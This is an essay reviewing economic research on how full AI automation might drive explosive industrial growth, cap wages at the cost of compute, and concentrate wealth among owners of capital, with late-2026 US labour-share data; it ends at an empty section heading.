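In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold: roughly twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers who move to manual jobs. This estimate seems too high. The best firms presumably already employ some of the best workers, so the first two gains overlap. Ten times the output would also take far more steel and electricity than existing mills and power stations could supply, however well AI directed their staff.

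In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and collectively build more robots and factories. Binder models this stage. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Small machines can reproduce faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as a limit for machines too. This is weak evidence about a whole economy, because animals don't make industrial goods such as steel beams.

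They expect growth to accelerate during the second stage because products get cheaper as companies make more of them. They estimate from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose each doubling takes a year at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so physical limits would eventually have to stop the acceleration.

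Binder's results suggest that cheaper robots would not be enough to cause this. Even free labour raises the rate only from 0.56 to 0.61, so buildings, smelters and power stations would also have to get much cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other type of capital could hold growth back if its costs fell more slowly.

Growth could be faster than Binder's first estimate even without new technology. Binder points out that the methods of 2017 suit an economy where labour is expensive. A robot economy could do without offices and drivers' cabs. It could build cheap equipment that wears out quickly, because a machine designed to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. It could also return to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel. That would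 be a good trade if robots were cheap. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

Some of these savings are much better supported than others. An economy without office workers wouldn't need office buildings. But Claude estimated how far engineers could cut the capital in each type of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates.

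### What Binder takes for granted

Binder's calculation makes a good case that an economy with no human workers could physically double in a year or two, but it gives no reason to expect that such an economy will exist. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. Binder grants that they may be right, but calls this a claim about technology rather than economics. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century.

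The equation also assumes that every sector can grow in proportion, so that a hundred steel mills need exactly ten times as much ore, machinery and land as ten mills. It treats the United States as a closed economy, in which American industries make everything, including the goods the country now imports. Most objections to explosive growth challenge one of these assumptions.

### Diminishing returns

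Many forecasts of explosive growth use a much simpler model than Binder's. Output is *Y* = *AK*^α, where *K* is capital, including AI workers, and *A* is technology. If α is exactly 1, doubling capital doubles output, and growth can continue at the same rate forever. If α is slightly less than 1, growth slows. If it is more than 1, growth accelerates without limit. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls this a "knife edge" and objects that the dramatic forecasts follow trivially from the choice of α.

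This is a fair criticism of claims about the very long run, but less of a problem for claims about the next few doublings. If we ignore wear and assume a constant share of output is reinvested, the growth rate is proportional to *K*^(α−1). If α is 0.9, growth is still 79% as fast after capital has grown tenfold, and half as fast after it has grown a thousandfold. Even if α is 0.7, the growth rate doesn't halve until capital has grown tenfold.

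The critique also argues that extra workers become less useful, as in Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrant labour keeps the value of each worker low. But Binder's economy adds machines and buildings in proportion to its workers. The only inputs it can't add are natural ones, such as land and ore, so α would be well below 1 only if those were already scarce.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth would speed up because a larger economy can pay for more research. They use an estimate that doubling cumulative research raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32. If doubling the physical inputs raises output by a factor of 2^0.68 or more, the two effects together at least double output, and growth doesn't slow down. The Foundation for American Innovation expects the 0.32 to fall towards zero as ideas get harder to find. That would weaken the case for ever-faster growth, but it wouldn't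 affect Binder's annual doubling, because his calculation assumes no research.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a newer paper, models a different path to runaway growth. Production generates data, companies use the data to automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more capital. Neither the automation nor the added capital leads to unlimited growth alone, but together they do. This also depends on automation continuing to spread until people hardly matter for production.

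### Chips as the slowest link

A sector can be a tiny part of the economy and still limit how fast the rest can grow. Chip production might be such a sector, since robots and data centres both need chips and it is the slowest of Forethought's three feedback loops.

Binder answers that chips make up so little of the necessary capital that an economy could afford to build far more capacity in advance. If a fab takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, demand will be eight times as high when the fab opens, so companies have to start eight times as many fabs as they would need now. If fabs took up 0.5% of output without any delay, they would take up about 4% with the three-year delay, which would be expensive but possible.

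This works if money can buy more capacity. Input-output tables can't show whether it can, because they record spending by whole industries and so don't identify a single supplier that can expand only gradually. They also average leading AI chips with much simpler ones, and assuming a closed economy means using American industry as a proxy for TSMC and ASML.

Recent growth in chip production gives some support to the case for annual doubling. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the number of AI chips produced is already doubling roughly every year. But some of that growth may come from switching existing fabs to AI chips from other products, which can't continue indefinitely. Binder finds chips and robots harder to analyse than energy or metals, and says in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that they could be the tighter constraint.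 Older types of chip might be enough for many robots, but until someone studies how fast the lithography supply chain could double, this is probably the weakest part of the case.

### Tasks that resist automation

Fast progress in some tasks can't sustain growth if other essential tasks lag behind, because the economy eventually runs short of people to do them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites this economic result, which is the basis for the most common objection to rapid growth.

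How soon this happens depends on how many such tasks there are and how easily other work can replace them. Let *f* be the share of tasks that still need people, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, if σ is below 1 and machines do the automated tasks in unlimited quantity, output rises by a factor of

(1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ))

If tasks can't replace each other at all (σ is zero) and people still do one task in twenty, output rises 20-fold. This is Binder's result for the last tasks, and it assumes, as he does, that displaced workers can do whatever work remains. With σ at one-third, output rises 32-fold if people still do a tenth of the tasks and eightfold if they do a quarter.

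These are one-time gains, so their effect on growth depends on how long automation takes. A 32-fold increase is growth of 41% a year if it takes ten years and 12% a year if it takes thirty. An eightfold increase over ten years is growth of 23% a year, which falls short of explosive growth but is about seven times the historical average.

The objection is therefore strong against growth that continues for many decades and against a slow transition, but weaker against a large, rapid increase. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that when tasks depend heavily on each other, automating the last few adds the most output. Growth could stay modest for years and then become very fast, so slow early growth would not be good evidence that later growth will be slow.

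### Energy and climate

Declining ore quality would do little to slow growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that copper and nickel mines might need two to three times as much capital after several doublings, but that worse ores of all kinds would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Oil is a more serious problem, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

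An economy that ran entirely on electricity would avoid both problems but grow more slowly. With Binder's projected costs for 2030, the round-the-clock rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. As in the second version of the machine and energy example, power stations that need more capital slow the whole economy's growth. Four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply, so the true solar figure would be lower.

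Binder's summary figures seem to understate this. Binder accounts for both worse ores and the switch to clean energy by doubling the capital that mining and fossil fuels need, which lowers the rate only to 0.70. If the economy is expected to stop using fossil fuels, a better starting point is 0.45 or 0.50, before subtracting delays and consumption. The faster methods would not help much. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, removing offices and other capital that exists only for people raises the rate to 1.15 with today's energy system, but the rate is 0.48 with electrification and today's solar farms.

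Better solar technology could remove most of this penalty. Lemoine (2025), in *Energy and Growth*, argues that only an energy source that people or machines can manufacture, such as solar panels, can fuel growth in the long run. Either the panels must return enough energy relative to the energy used to make them, or they must be made by robots that are themselves made using robots and energy. Lemoine also describes how an economy that runs on oil and gas can shrink if each deposit yields too little energy to reinvest in opening the next one.

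Solar panels today take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mostly because they have to survive outdoors for decades. Binder designed a system that lasts only one year. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, it would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. When he adds the factories that make it and supply chain delays, the fastest doubling time is 16 days. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and it shows only that energy need not prevent such fast growth. Even if energy were free, today's methods for everything else would take more than five months to double the economy.

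Sunlight sets a more distant limit. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, so an economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach this limit in a decade.

### Regulation

Governments could refuse to allow any of this. They could limit the training of AI models, require humans in certain jobs, or be slow to approve mines and power stations.

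Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but doubts it would stop one. If a state banned the robots, the factories would go up in a neighboring one, and two countries that agreed on a ban would have to enforce it on everyone else. In an interview with Forethought, he also discussed why competition makes it hard for any country to keep growth low.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, and the history they recount gives this view some support. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s Parliament had given up the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu do allow that a large and visible AI failure could frighten governments into acting together.

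Chips might be easier to control than spinning machines. A fab is too big to smuggle, and only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A few governments could probably deny those chips to most of the world for years. It is much less certain that they would also restrain themselves, since they would have the most to gain from going ahead.

### Who would buy the output

Factories produce things because people want to buy them. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that if owners spent all their income on more capital, production would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse. It also argues that the value of goods depends on human buyers, so growth of 30% a year might be meaningless in a world of abundance.

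Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. On that estimate, output could double more than three times before demand for ordinary goods ran out, provided that people had the income to buy them. Governments can also buy weapons, and companies can buy machines, even if these never produce anything for consumers.

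The argument about value is stronger, and it partly explains why Binder counts physical output and does not forecast GDP. Suppose people spend half their income on manufactured goods and half on services from other people, such as childcare. If the quantity of goods rises tenfold, services stay the same, and the price of goods falls enough that people still spend half their income on them, real GDP rises only about threefold. Steel production could therefore grow much faster than official GDP.

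Somebody also has to finance the investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) points out that workers contribute savings as well as labour. It defines "breakaway" as the point where savings from capital and AI labour income cover all the investment that further automation needs.

Suppose national income is 100 a year and automation needs 18 of investment a year. Workers earn 60 and save 5% of it, which is 3. Owners earn 40 and save 40% of it, which is 16. Their combined savings of 19 cover the investment, but the owners' savings alone do not. If automation moves income from workers to owners, the owners' savings will be enough once their income reaches 45, even if workers save nothing.

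## Wages when workers can be manufactured

A company that can choose between a person and a machine for the same job won't pay the person more than the machine costs. If machines could do every job, and factories could make more of them, the cost of a machine would limit pay everywhere. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would then happen to wages. He joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council the same year.

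### Work done by people or by compute

Restrepo divides production into a long list of kinds of work. People or computers can do each kind:

work done = human labour + compute / α

Here α is the compute it takes to match one unit of human work. If nobody knows how to automate the work, α is infinite. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes α finite for every kind of work. This definition doesn't require AI to do the work at a competitive cost, so α could be finite but far too high for automation to be worthwhile. For physical jobs, "compute" includes energy and the control of machines.

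Restrepo also assumes that compute grows without limit and that markets are competitive, so workers and the owners of compute each receive what they add to output.

The model then separates work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Output can't grow without limit unless the amount of bottleneck work, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure. Output can keep growing while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed, without the price of that work rising very far. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

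Companies eventually automate all the bottleneck work. If they left some of it to people, the amount done would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew, and an extra hour of it would become more and more valuable. Because the compute needed to replace that hour (α) is finite, the hour would at some point be worth more than the compute, and companies would start using compute instead. This argument doesn't apply to supplementary work, which may never become valuable enough to automate.

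### Why comparative advantage doesn't protect essential jobs

A common reply is that people would still have a comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at everything, its lead would be smaller at some tasks, and both sides would gain if people specialised in those. A small made-up economy shows whether this argument holds as compute grows.

Suppose each of 100 people can either generate one unit of power or make one machine repair per day. One unit of output takes one unit of power and one repair. AI needs one unit of compute to generate a unit of power and ten to make a repair, so people have a comparative advantage in repairs.

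With no compute, half the people do each job and output is 50, or 0.5 per person. With 100 units of compute, machines generate all the power, people make all the repairs, and output is 100. This is the specialisation the reply predicts.

Now suppose there are 10,000 units of compute. If people still made all the repairs, output would remain 100, however much power the machines generated. But if the machines use 1,000 units of compute to generate 1,000 units of power and the other 9,000 to make 900 repairs, people can make the remaining 100 and output rises to 1,000. People still make repairs, where they have a comparative advantage, but machines now make most of them.

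Restrepo points out that this is consistent with trade theory. When one country is much larger than the other, the large country (here, the AI) makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

### From multiplication to addition

Once machines do both jobs, output in this economy follows a simple formula:

output = (compute + 10 × number of people) / 11

A unit of output takes eleven units of compute, one for power and ten for the repair. A person who makes the repair saves ten of them, so a person is worth the same as ten units of compute. Before this point, people and compute made each other more productive, but afterwards their contributions add up. Restrepo proves that this happens with any production process that has constant returns to scale, where doubling the inputs doubles the output. If some supplementary work stays with people, it adds a further amount to output that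 compute doesn't increase.

Under the formula, one more person adds 10/11, or 0.91, to output, so a competitive employer pays a wage of 0.91. With 10,000 units of compute, the 100 workers together earn 91 out of 1,000, a labour share of 9%. With a million units, output is 91,000 and each worker still earns 0.91, but the labour share is 0.1%. The wage stays positive because compute is never free, and the labour share tends to zero because the wage stops growing while output keeps growing.

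Workers with several skills should do whichever job saves the most compute, so the most compute-intensive task they can do sets the cap on their wages. Those who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, because companies would otherwise automate the work.

This is a long way off if it depends on the total amount of compute. Restrepo cites an estimate, based on data from early 2023, that the world's computing hardware could perform about 10^21 operations per second. If replacing a worker takes 10^15 operations per second, that hardware could have replaced about a million workers at a time. The supply has grown a lot since then, but the human workforce numbers in the billions.

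### What a replacement would cost

Binder's $425,000 server gives a rough illustration of the wage cap. It supplies 30 PFLOP/s, or 30 × 10^15 operations per second. The price is realistic, since ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts Nvidia's DGX H200 server at about $450,000.

Suppose capital has to earn 80% a year, including wear, because its owners could invest in a very fast-growing economy instead. Each PFLOP/s costs about $14,200 to buy, so it must earn about $11,300 a year, or $1.29 an hour if the server runs around the clock. The table shows the resulting wage cap for someone who works 2,000 hours a year.

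| Compute needed for the job | Cost per hour | Cost of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 PFLOP/s | $1.29 | $2,600 |
| 10 PFLOP/s | $13 | $26,000 |
| 100 PFLOP/s | $129 | $260,000 |
| 1,000 PFLOP/s | $1,290 | $2.6 million |

The rows cover the range that Restrepo uses for the computing power of a human brain. Average private-sector pay in the United States was $38.10 an hour in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). On these assumptions, compute would cost the same as the average worker if the job needed about 29 PFLOP/s, nearly a whole server. The cap could be too low to live on or so high that it would affect almost no one, depending on how much compute a job needs, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. The brain may be a poor guide, since AI could need much more or much less compute than a brain to do the same job.

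The other assumptions matter less. If a server did useful work only half the time, each hour of work would cost twice as much. If capital had to earn only 30% a year, the $2,600 would fall to about $1,000. Very fast growth would therefore support wages, because it would raise the return capital has to earn and make compute more expensive to rent. Manual work also requires a robot. Binder's $30,000 robot, working around the clock at the rate of return behind the $2,600 figure, would add about $5,500 per 2,000 hours before repairs. If a plumber's job and an accountant's job needed equal amounts of compute, the cap on the plumber's wage would be higher.

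The cap would also fall over time. If computing prices keep falling as fast as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, the cap in each row of the table would fall to the one in the row above in about eight years. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) expect slower progress. They show that the annual fall in quality-adjusted microprocessor prices slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. At 8% a year, a tenfold fall takes about 28 years. They expect AI chips, which have kept improving for longer than ordinary processors, to run into the same physical limits.

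### What the wage would buy

A wage of $2,600 a year would buy more than it does today, because prices would fall too. If machines can do 2,000 hours of work for that amount, the products of that work should get much cheaper. In an economy where work was the only cost, someone on the capped wage could still buy everything they used to be able to make in a year.

Real goods take more than labor to produce, so the result depends on what people buy. Suppose a household spends half its income on goods whose prices fall by 90% and half on housing whose price doesn't change. The same purchases then cost 55% as much, and a wage of $26,000 buys what $47,000 would buy today. That is still much less than the $76,000 the average American worker would earn for 2,000 hours of work.

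Restrepo argues more generally that workers as a group can't lose as long as compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced everything the old way, constant returns to scale would let each of them produce as much as before AI. If the wages they gave up were lower than that, their move would raise total output. But competitive markets already maximize output, so average wages outside the zone must be at least as high as they were before AI.

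The two-job economy gives the same result. Workers produce 0.5 each without compute and earn 0.91 when it is plentiful. A higher average doesn't guarantee that any particular worker gains, since many people's pay could fall while the average rose.

### The starting point matters

Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy that has no compute and can't automate anything. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain if the starting point were today's economy, which is already partly automated.

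The two-job economy gives some support to their view. Suppose there are 10,000 units of compute, but AI can only generate power. People make all 100 repairs, and output is 100. Power is so plentiful that more compute would not raise output, so the workers receive all the output, or 1.0 each. Then someone discovers how to automate repairs at ten units of compute each. Output rises tenfold, but the wage drops to 0.91. If the method needs only two units per repair, output rises 34-fold, but the wage drops to 0.67.

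The workers still earn more than the 0.5 they would make without AI, but a third less than they did the day before the discovery. Their pay fell because full automation ended the skill shortage that partial automation had created.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Korinek and Suh (2024), reaches a gloomier conclusion by modelling wages as the result of a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work left for people, and wages may rise forever. If the complexity of human tasks has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. They may also fall before then if automation outpaces capital growth. Part of the disagreement with Restrepo is about what to compare wages with, because a wage can fall far below its peak and still be higher than it would have been without automation.

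### Scarce land and wages below subsistence

Restrepo's result can fail if production needs something that neither people nor machines can make. Workers in the zone without AI would still need land, for example, and would have to compete for it with the AI economy. The most pessimistic forecast is based on this argument. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett put the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

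Barnett uses a standard production function:

*Y* = *A* *L*^*a* *K*^*b* *W*^*c*

Here *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *L* is labour (people and AI), *K* is other capital and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1. The wage is what one more worker adds to output.

In the short run, AI workers might multiply much faster than railways and factories. If *a* is 0.6 and labour grows tenfold while nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. Barnett thinks better technology could offset this for many years. The fall would also be much smaller in Binder's economy, where machines and buildings grow along with the workforce.

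The long-run argument is about land, energy and other things that investment can't increase. If land has an exponent of 0.1 in the production function, technology doesn't change, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, the wage falls by half. That is a serious loss, but it would leave the average American far above subsistence. If only total output mattered, pushing wages down to subsistence would take either far more growth or a larger role for land.

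Land, however, becomes about 500 times as expensive. Someone who now spends 1% of their wage on the land that grows their food would need ten times their wage for it. The main danger, then, is that machines would outbid people for the few things people can't do without, even while the average wage bought plenty of manufactured goods.

This depends on machines and farms needing the same land. Solar panels and data centres might go in deserts, and people could grow food on much less land if energy were cheap. Better technology would also help. Barnett expects this help to run out because technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument is convincing about the very distant future, but it gives little support to a one-in-three chance within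 20 years.

Comparative advantage doesn't prevent wages from falling below subsistence. Barnett argues that it shows people would gain from trading with AI, but not that they would earn enough to eat. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages that fell too low eventually rose again because hunger reduced the number of workers. If AI can replace the lost workers, wages can fall as low as the cost of running the AI, which might need less energy than a person.

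Barnett forecasts wages, not living standards, since people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. Restrepo makes a similar point about land. Even if wages fell, wages and rents together would rise, so living standards would depend heavily on who received the rents. Thompson and colleagues also suggest that shortages of materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth. If shortages stopped machines from multiplying, they would also slow the fall in the cost of replacing people.

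### Work that people want from people

The wage cap would not apply to work that machines couldn't do at any price. People might want some services to come from a human, and the pay of the workers who provide them could then keep rising with everyone else's income.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch would matter in much work. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He argues that few patients would still insist on a human, and that even fewer parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor. In the model, the value of a human touch is just a higher α, so making up for it takes more compute.

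AI can substitute well for human workers in services that people buy for their results, but less well where people are paying for a human performance. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian cite professional sport, whose appeal depends on human struggle and achievement. A robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds would not be a substitute for an Olympic sprinter. They don't think such exceptions would stop growth, because AI only needs to do the work that growth depends on. They therefore suggest defining AGI as AI that can do that work.

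How much this would help workers depends on how spending on human services grows. Suppose national income is 100 today and workers earn 60. If income rises to 10,000 and people spend 5% of it on services that only humans can provide, workers earn 500, more than eight times what they earn today, even though their share of income falls from 60% to 5%. If people want only a fixed amount of these services and spend 20 on them, workers' pay falls by two-thirds.

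The spending may grow. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that as people get richer, their demand shifts towards things like healthcare, education and entertainment. Restrepo's model can't capture this shift because it assumes constant returns to scale. But people buy healthcare and education largely for their results, so the historical evidence doesn't show that they will keep wanting humans to provide them. Neither paper estimates how much demand for human providers would remain.

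Even heavy spending might not support many workers. A few athletes and musicians can entertain millions of people, and if most other jobs disappeared, many people would want those left. The discussants also point out that some people work partly to express themselves creatively or to learn. These people might accept very low pay for work they enjoy, so humans would still do the work but wouldn't earn a living from it.

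### A smaller share and higher pay

Until full automation, wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls, if automation raises output per worker enough to make up for the smaller share.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, tried to measure which effect is larger. They proved that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. Using data from the United States and eleven other rich countries, they estimated that the actual share was above that level in all twelve, which suggests that more automation would raise average wages. For the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share was associated with a rise of about 2.4% in wages. They attribute about 16% of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

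These numbers are less reliable than the theorem. Their formula includes the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the result depends on the units used to measure capital. Measuring it in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change the estimate a lot and could reverse its sign. In effect, choosing the units means assuming how much capital it takes to replace an hour of work, which the historical data don't show.

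The estimate also applies to small changes from the present share. If capital per worker is fixed, the theory implies that wages fall again once the share drops far enough, and reach zero when the share reaches zero. In Restrepo's model, wages can stay positive as the share approaches zero only because compute keeps growing.

Autor and Kausik also warn that their result assumes the labour share is falling because of new technology or more capital. If companies are instead using growing market power to keep prices high or pay low, a falling share would go with lower wages. The average can also hide large losses in particular industries. A simulation in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) supports the more general point that wages and the labour share can move separately. In the simulation, wages mostly followed the stock of knowledge, while the labour share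 mostly followed the amount of capital per worker.

### Wages during the transition

How smoothly wages adjust depends on what holds automation back. If AI can do a job but compute is scarce, Restrepo expects companies to automate it gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least compute, while workers move to the others. Total wages rise throughout, though pay in a particular occupation may fall for a while. If compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate a task, companies automate it as soon as somebody works out how. Pay can then drop suddenly, and automating the last task in an occupation always causes a drop because the workers have nowhere else to use their skill.

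The second pattern can also produce very high wages before the drop. While AI can't do one kind of bottleneck work, the people who can do it earn a scarcity premium, like the repairers who earned 1.0 each. If AI learns office work years before robots learn physical work, this premium would go to manual workers.

An industrial boom would add to the advantage of skilled manual workers. Binder's fast-growing economy puts much more of its output into construction and machinery than today's does. If that investment began before robots could do the work, data centres, fabs and power stations would all need electricians, welders and crane operators at the same time. Training more of them takes years, so employers would have to compete for them by offering higher wages. AI could also make each worker more productive by handling design and planning.

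Former office workers would limit the rise in pay for physical work, because they would need jobs and many could do simple physical tasks under AI's direction. Pay might therefore rise only briefly for the simplest work but stay high longer for skills that take practice, such as welding. Higher prices for physical goods would also cancel part of the rise in pay.

The premium would last until robots could do the job for less, which could take a long time for some jobs. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already perform. It found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But the study dates from 2024, and a robot that can learn many jobs would spread its cost over far more work than a system built for one task.

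### Jobs and the labour share in late 2026

American employment has so far shown little sign of mass replacement. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Revisions took another 78,000 off the figures for September and October. But Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that unemployment fell to 4%. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) noted that economists found the jobs report confusing and hard to reconcile with other indicators. November's loss is also tiny in an economy with only 6.9 million people unemployed.

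The labour share, the share of business output that goes to workers, has changed more clearly. It fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). The records go back to 1947, and the share was 63.9% in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell another 0.7% in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.4%.

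By a broader measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all income earned in the United States in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income.

Real hourly pay fell by 0.1% over the year to the second quarter, so it did not make up for this (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). In the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% while the labour cost of each unit of output fell by 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). One year is too short to test Autor and Kausik's theory, but this one doesn't fit their hopeful case, in which a smaller share comes with better pay.

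AI probably isn't the main cause of the fall in workers' share of U.S. national income. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so more than half of the fall since 2000 came before modern language models existed. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

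## Who would own the machines, and how wealth would be distributed

As less of national income goes to workers, people's incomes depend more on what they own. American workers still receive 49.6% of the country's income, by the measure Main Street Independent reported. Most of the rest goes to owners, and wealth is distributed much more unequally than income.

According to CBS News, the richest 1% of American households held 31.7% of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the largest share since the Federal Reserve began tracking it in 1989. FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026) puts their holdings at $54.5 trillion, and FRED's *Net Worth Held by the 90th to 99th Wealth Percentiles* (2026) gives $63 trillion for the next 9%. Together, the top 10% owned about 68% of all wealth. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026)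 attributes the recent rise in inequality mainly to three years of stock market gains.

Stock ownership is even more concentrated than other wealth. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives figures for that concentration.

| American households | Share of all wealth, 2025 | Share of publicly traded stock, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
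| Richest 1% | 32% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 37% | 39% |
| Other 90% | 32% | 7% |

If all national income went to owners in proportion to their total wealth, the bottom 90% of households would get about a third of it. They would get 7% if it were divided in proportion to stock ownership instead.

Trammell and Patel expect company stock to gain much more from automation than houses, which make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. An ordinary house doesn't help make chips, robots or energy. Little of its value comes from land that could be used for a solar farm, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so they would receive nothing however much the machines earned.

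### Trammell and Patel's argument

The essay revives the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it.

Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets less use from a third hammer than from the first two. So as the rich accumulated capital, each extra machine earned less and workers became more valuable. But if robots can hold the hammers, capital can grow without running short of hands, and this check on inequality disappears.

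Their forecast needs four premises:

1. Machines can replace human labour well enough that capital keeps earning a good return as it accumulates.
2. Some people persistently save more than others or earn higher returns.
3. Large fortunes survive, because nobody seizes them and their owners don't give them away or squander them.
4. Governments don't redistribute much.

If all four hold, nearly everything eventually belongs to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs. The most patient investors among them end up with the most.

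### Whether capital would keep earning

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes the first premise. People invest only if they expect a machine to earn enough to cover wear and obsolescence and to reward them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine must earn 33% of its value a year. For accumulation to push labour's share of income to zero, returns would have to stay above this level however much capital existed. Albrecht thinks they might not, because land could run short or consumers might get very little value from the trillionth chip. Capital's share of income could then settle at 70% or 80%.

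This is a good objection to the claim that capital will take everything, but most of the inequality would remain. If capital received 80% of income and households shared it in proportion to the stock they own, the bottom 90% would get less than 6% of national income from capital. Even if they also earned every wage in the country, their total share would be under 26%.

Returns could also fall a long way before reaching the minimum that savers need. Binder's automated economy could grow by 56% a year after replacing worn-out equipment, while Albrecht's savers need a return of only 3–5%. Rapid obsolescence would reduce returns most for robots and data centres, which make up a small part of Binder's economy. The first premise could therefore hold for many doublings, even if it eventually fails.

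Competition might reduce the profits of AI companies much sooner. Trammell and Patel mention that railways mostly enriched people who bought and sold goods, rather than the railways' owners. But competition only removes rents, which are returns above what it takes to make an investment worthwhile. It can't push returns below that level for long, because people would stop building factories. Competition would therefore move wealth from AI companies to customers and the owners of other businesses, without giving capital to people who have none.

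Those people would still gain from lower prices if they had some income. The investor Garry Tan argued in response to the essay that open markets do far more good than redistribution. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz answers that people without enough capital would starve if their labour were worth nothing, however far prices fell.

Returns could instead go to landowners. Owners of natural resources now receive about 5% of the world's income, and Trammell and Patel see little sign that this share is rising. They expect it to eventually approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. That would change who is rich, but it wouldn't spread wealth more evenly unless land had many owners.

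### How gaps in wealth compound

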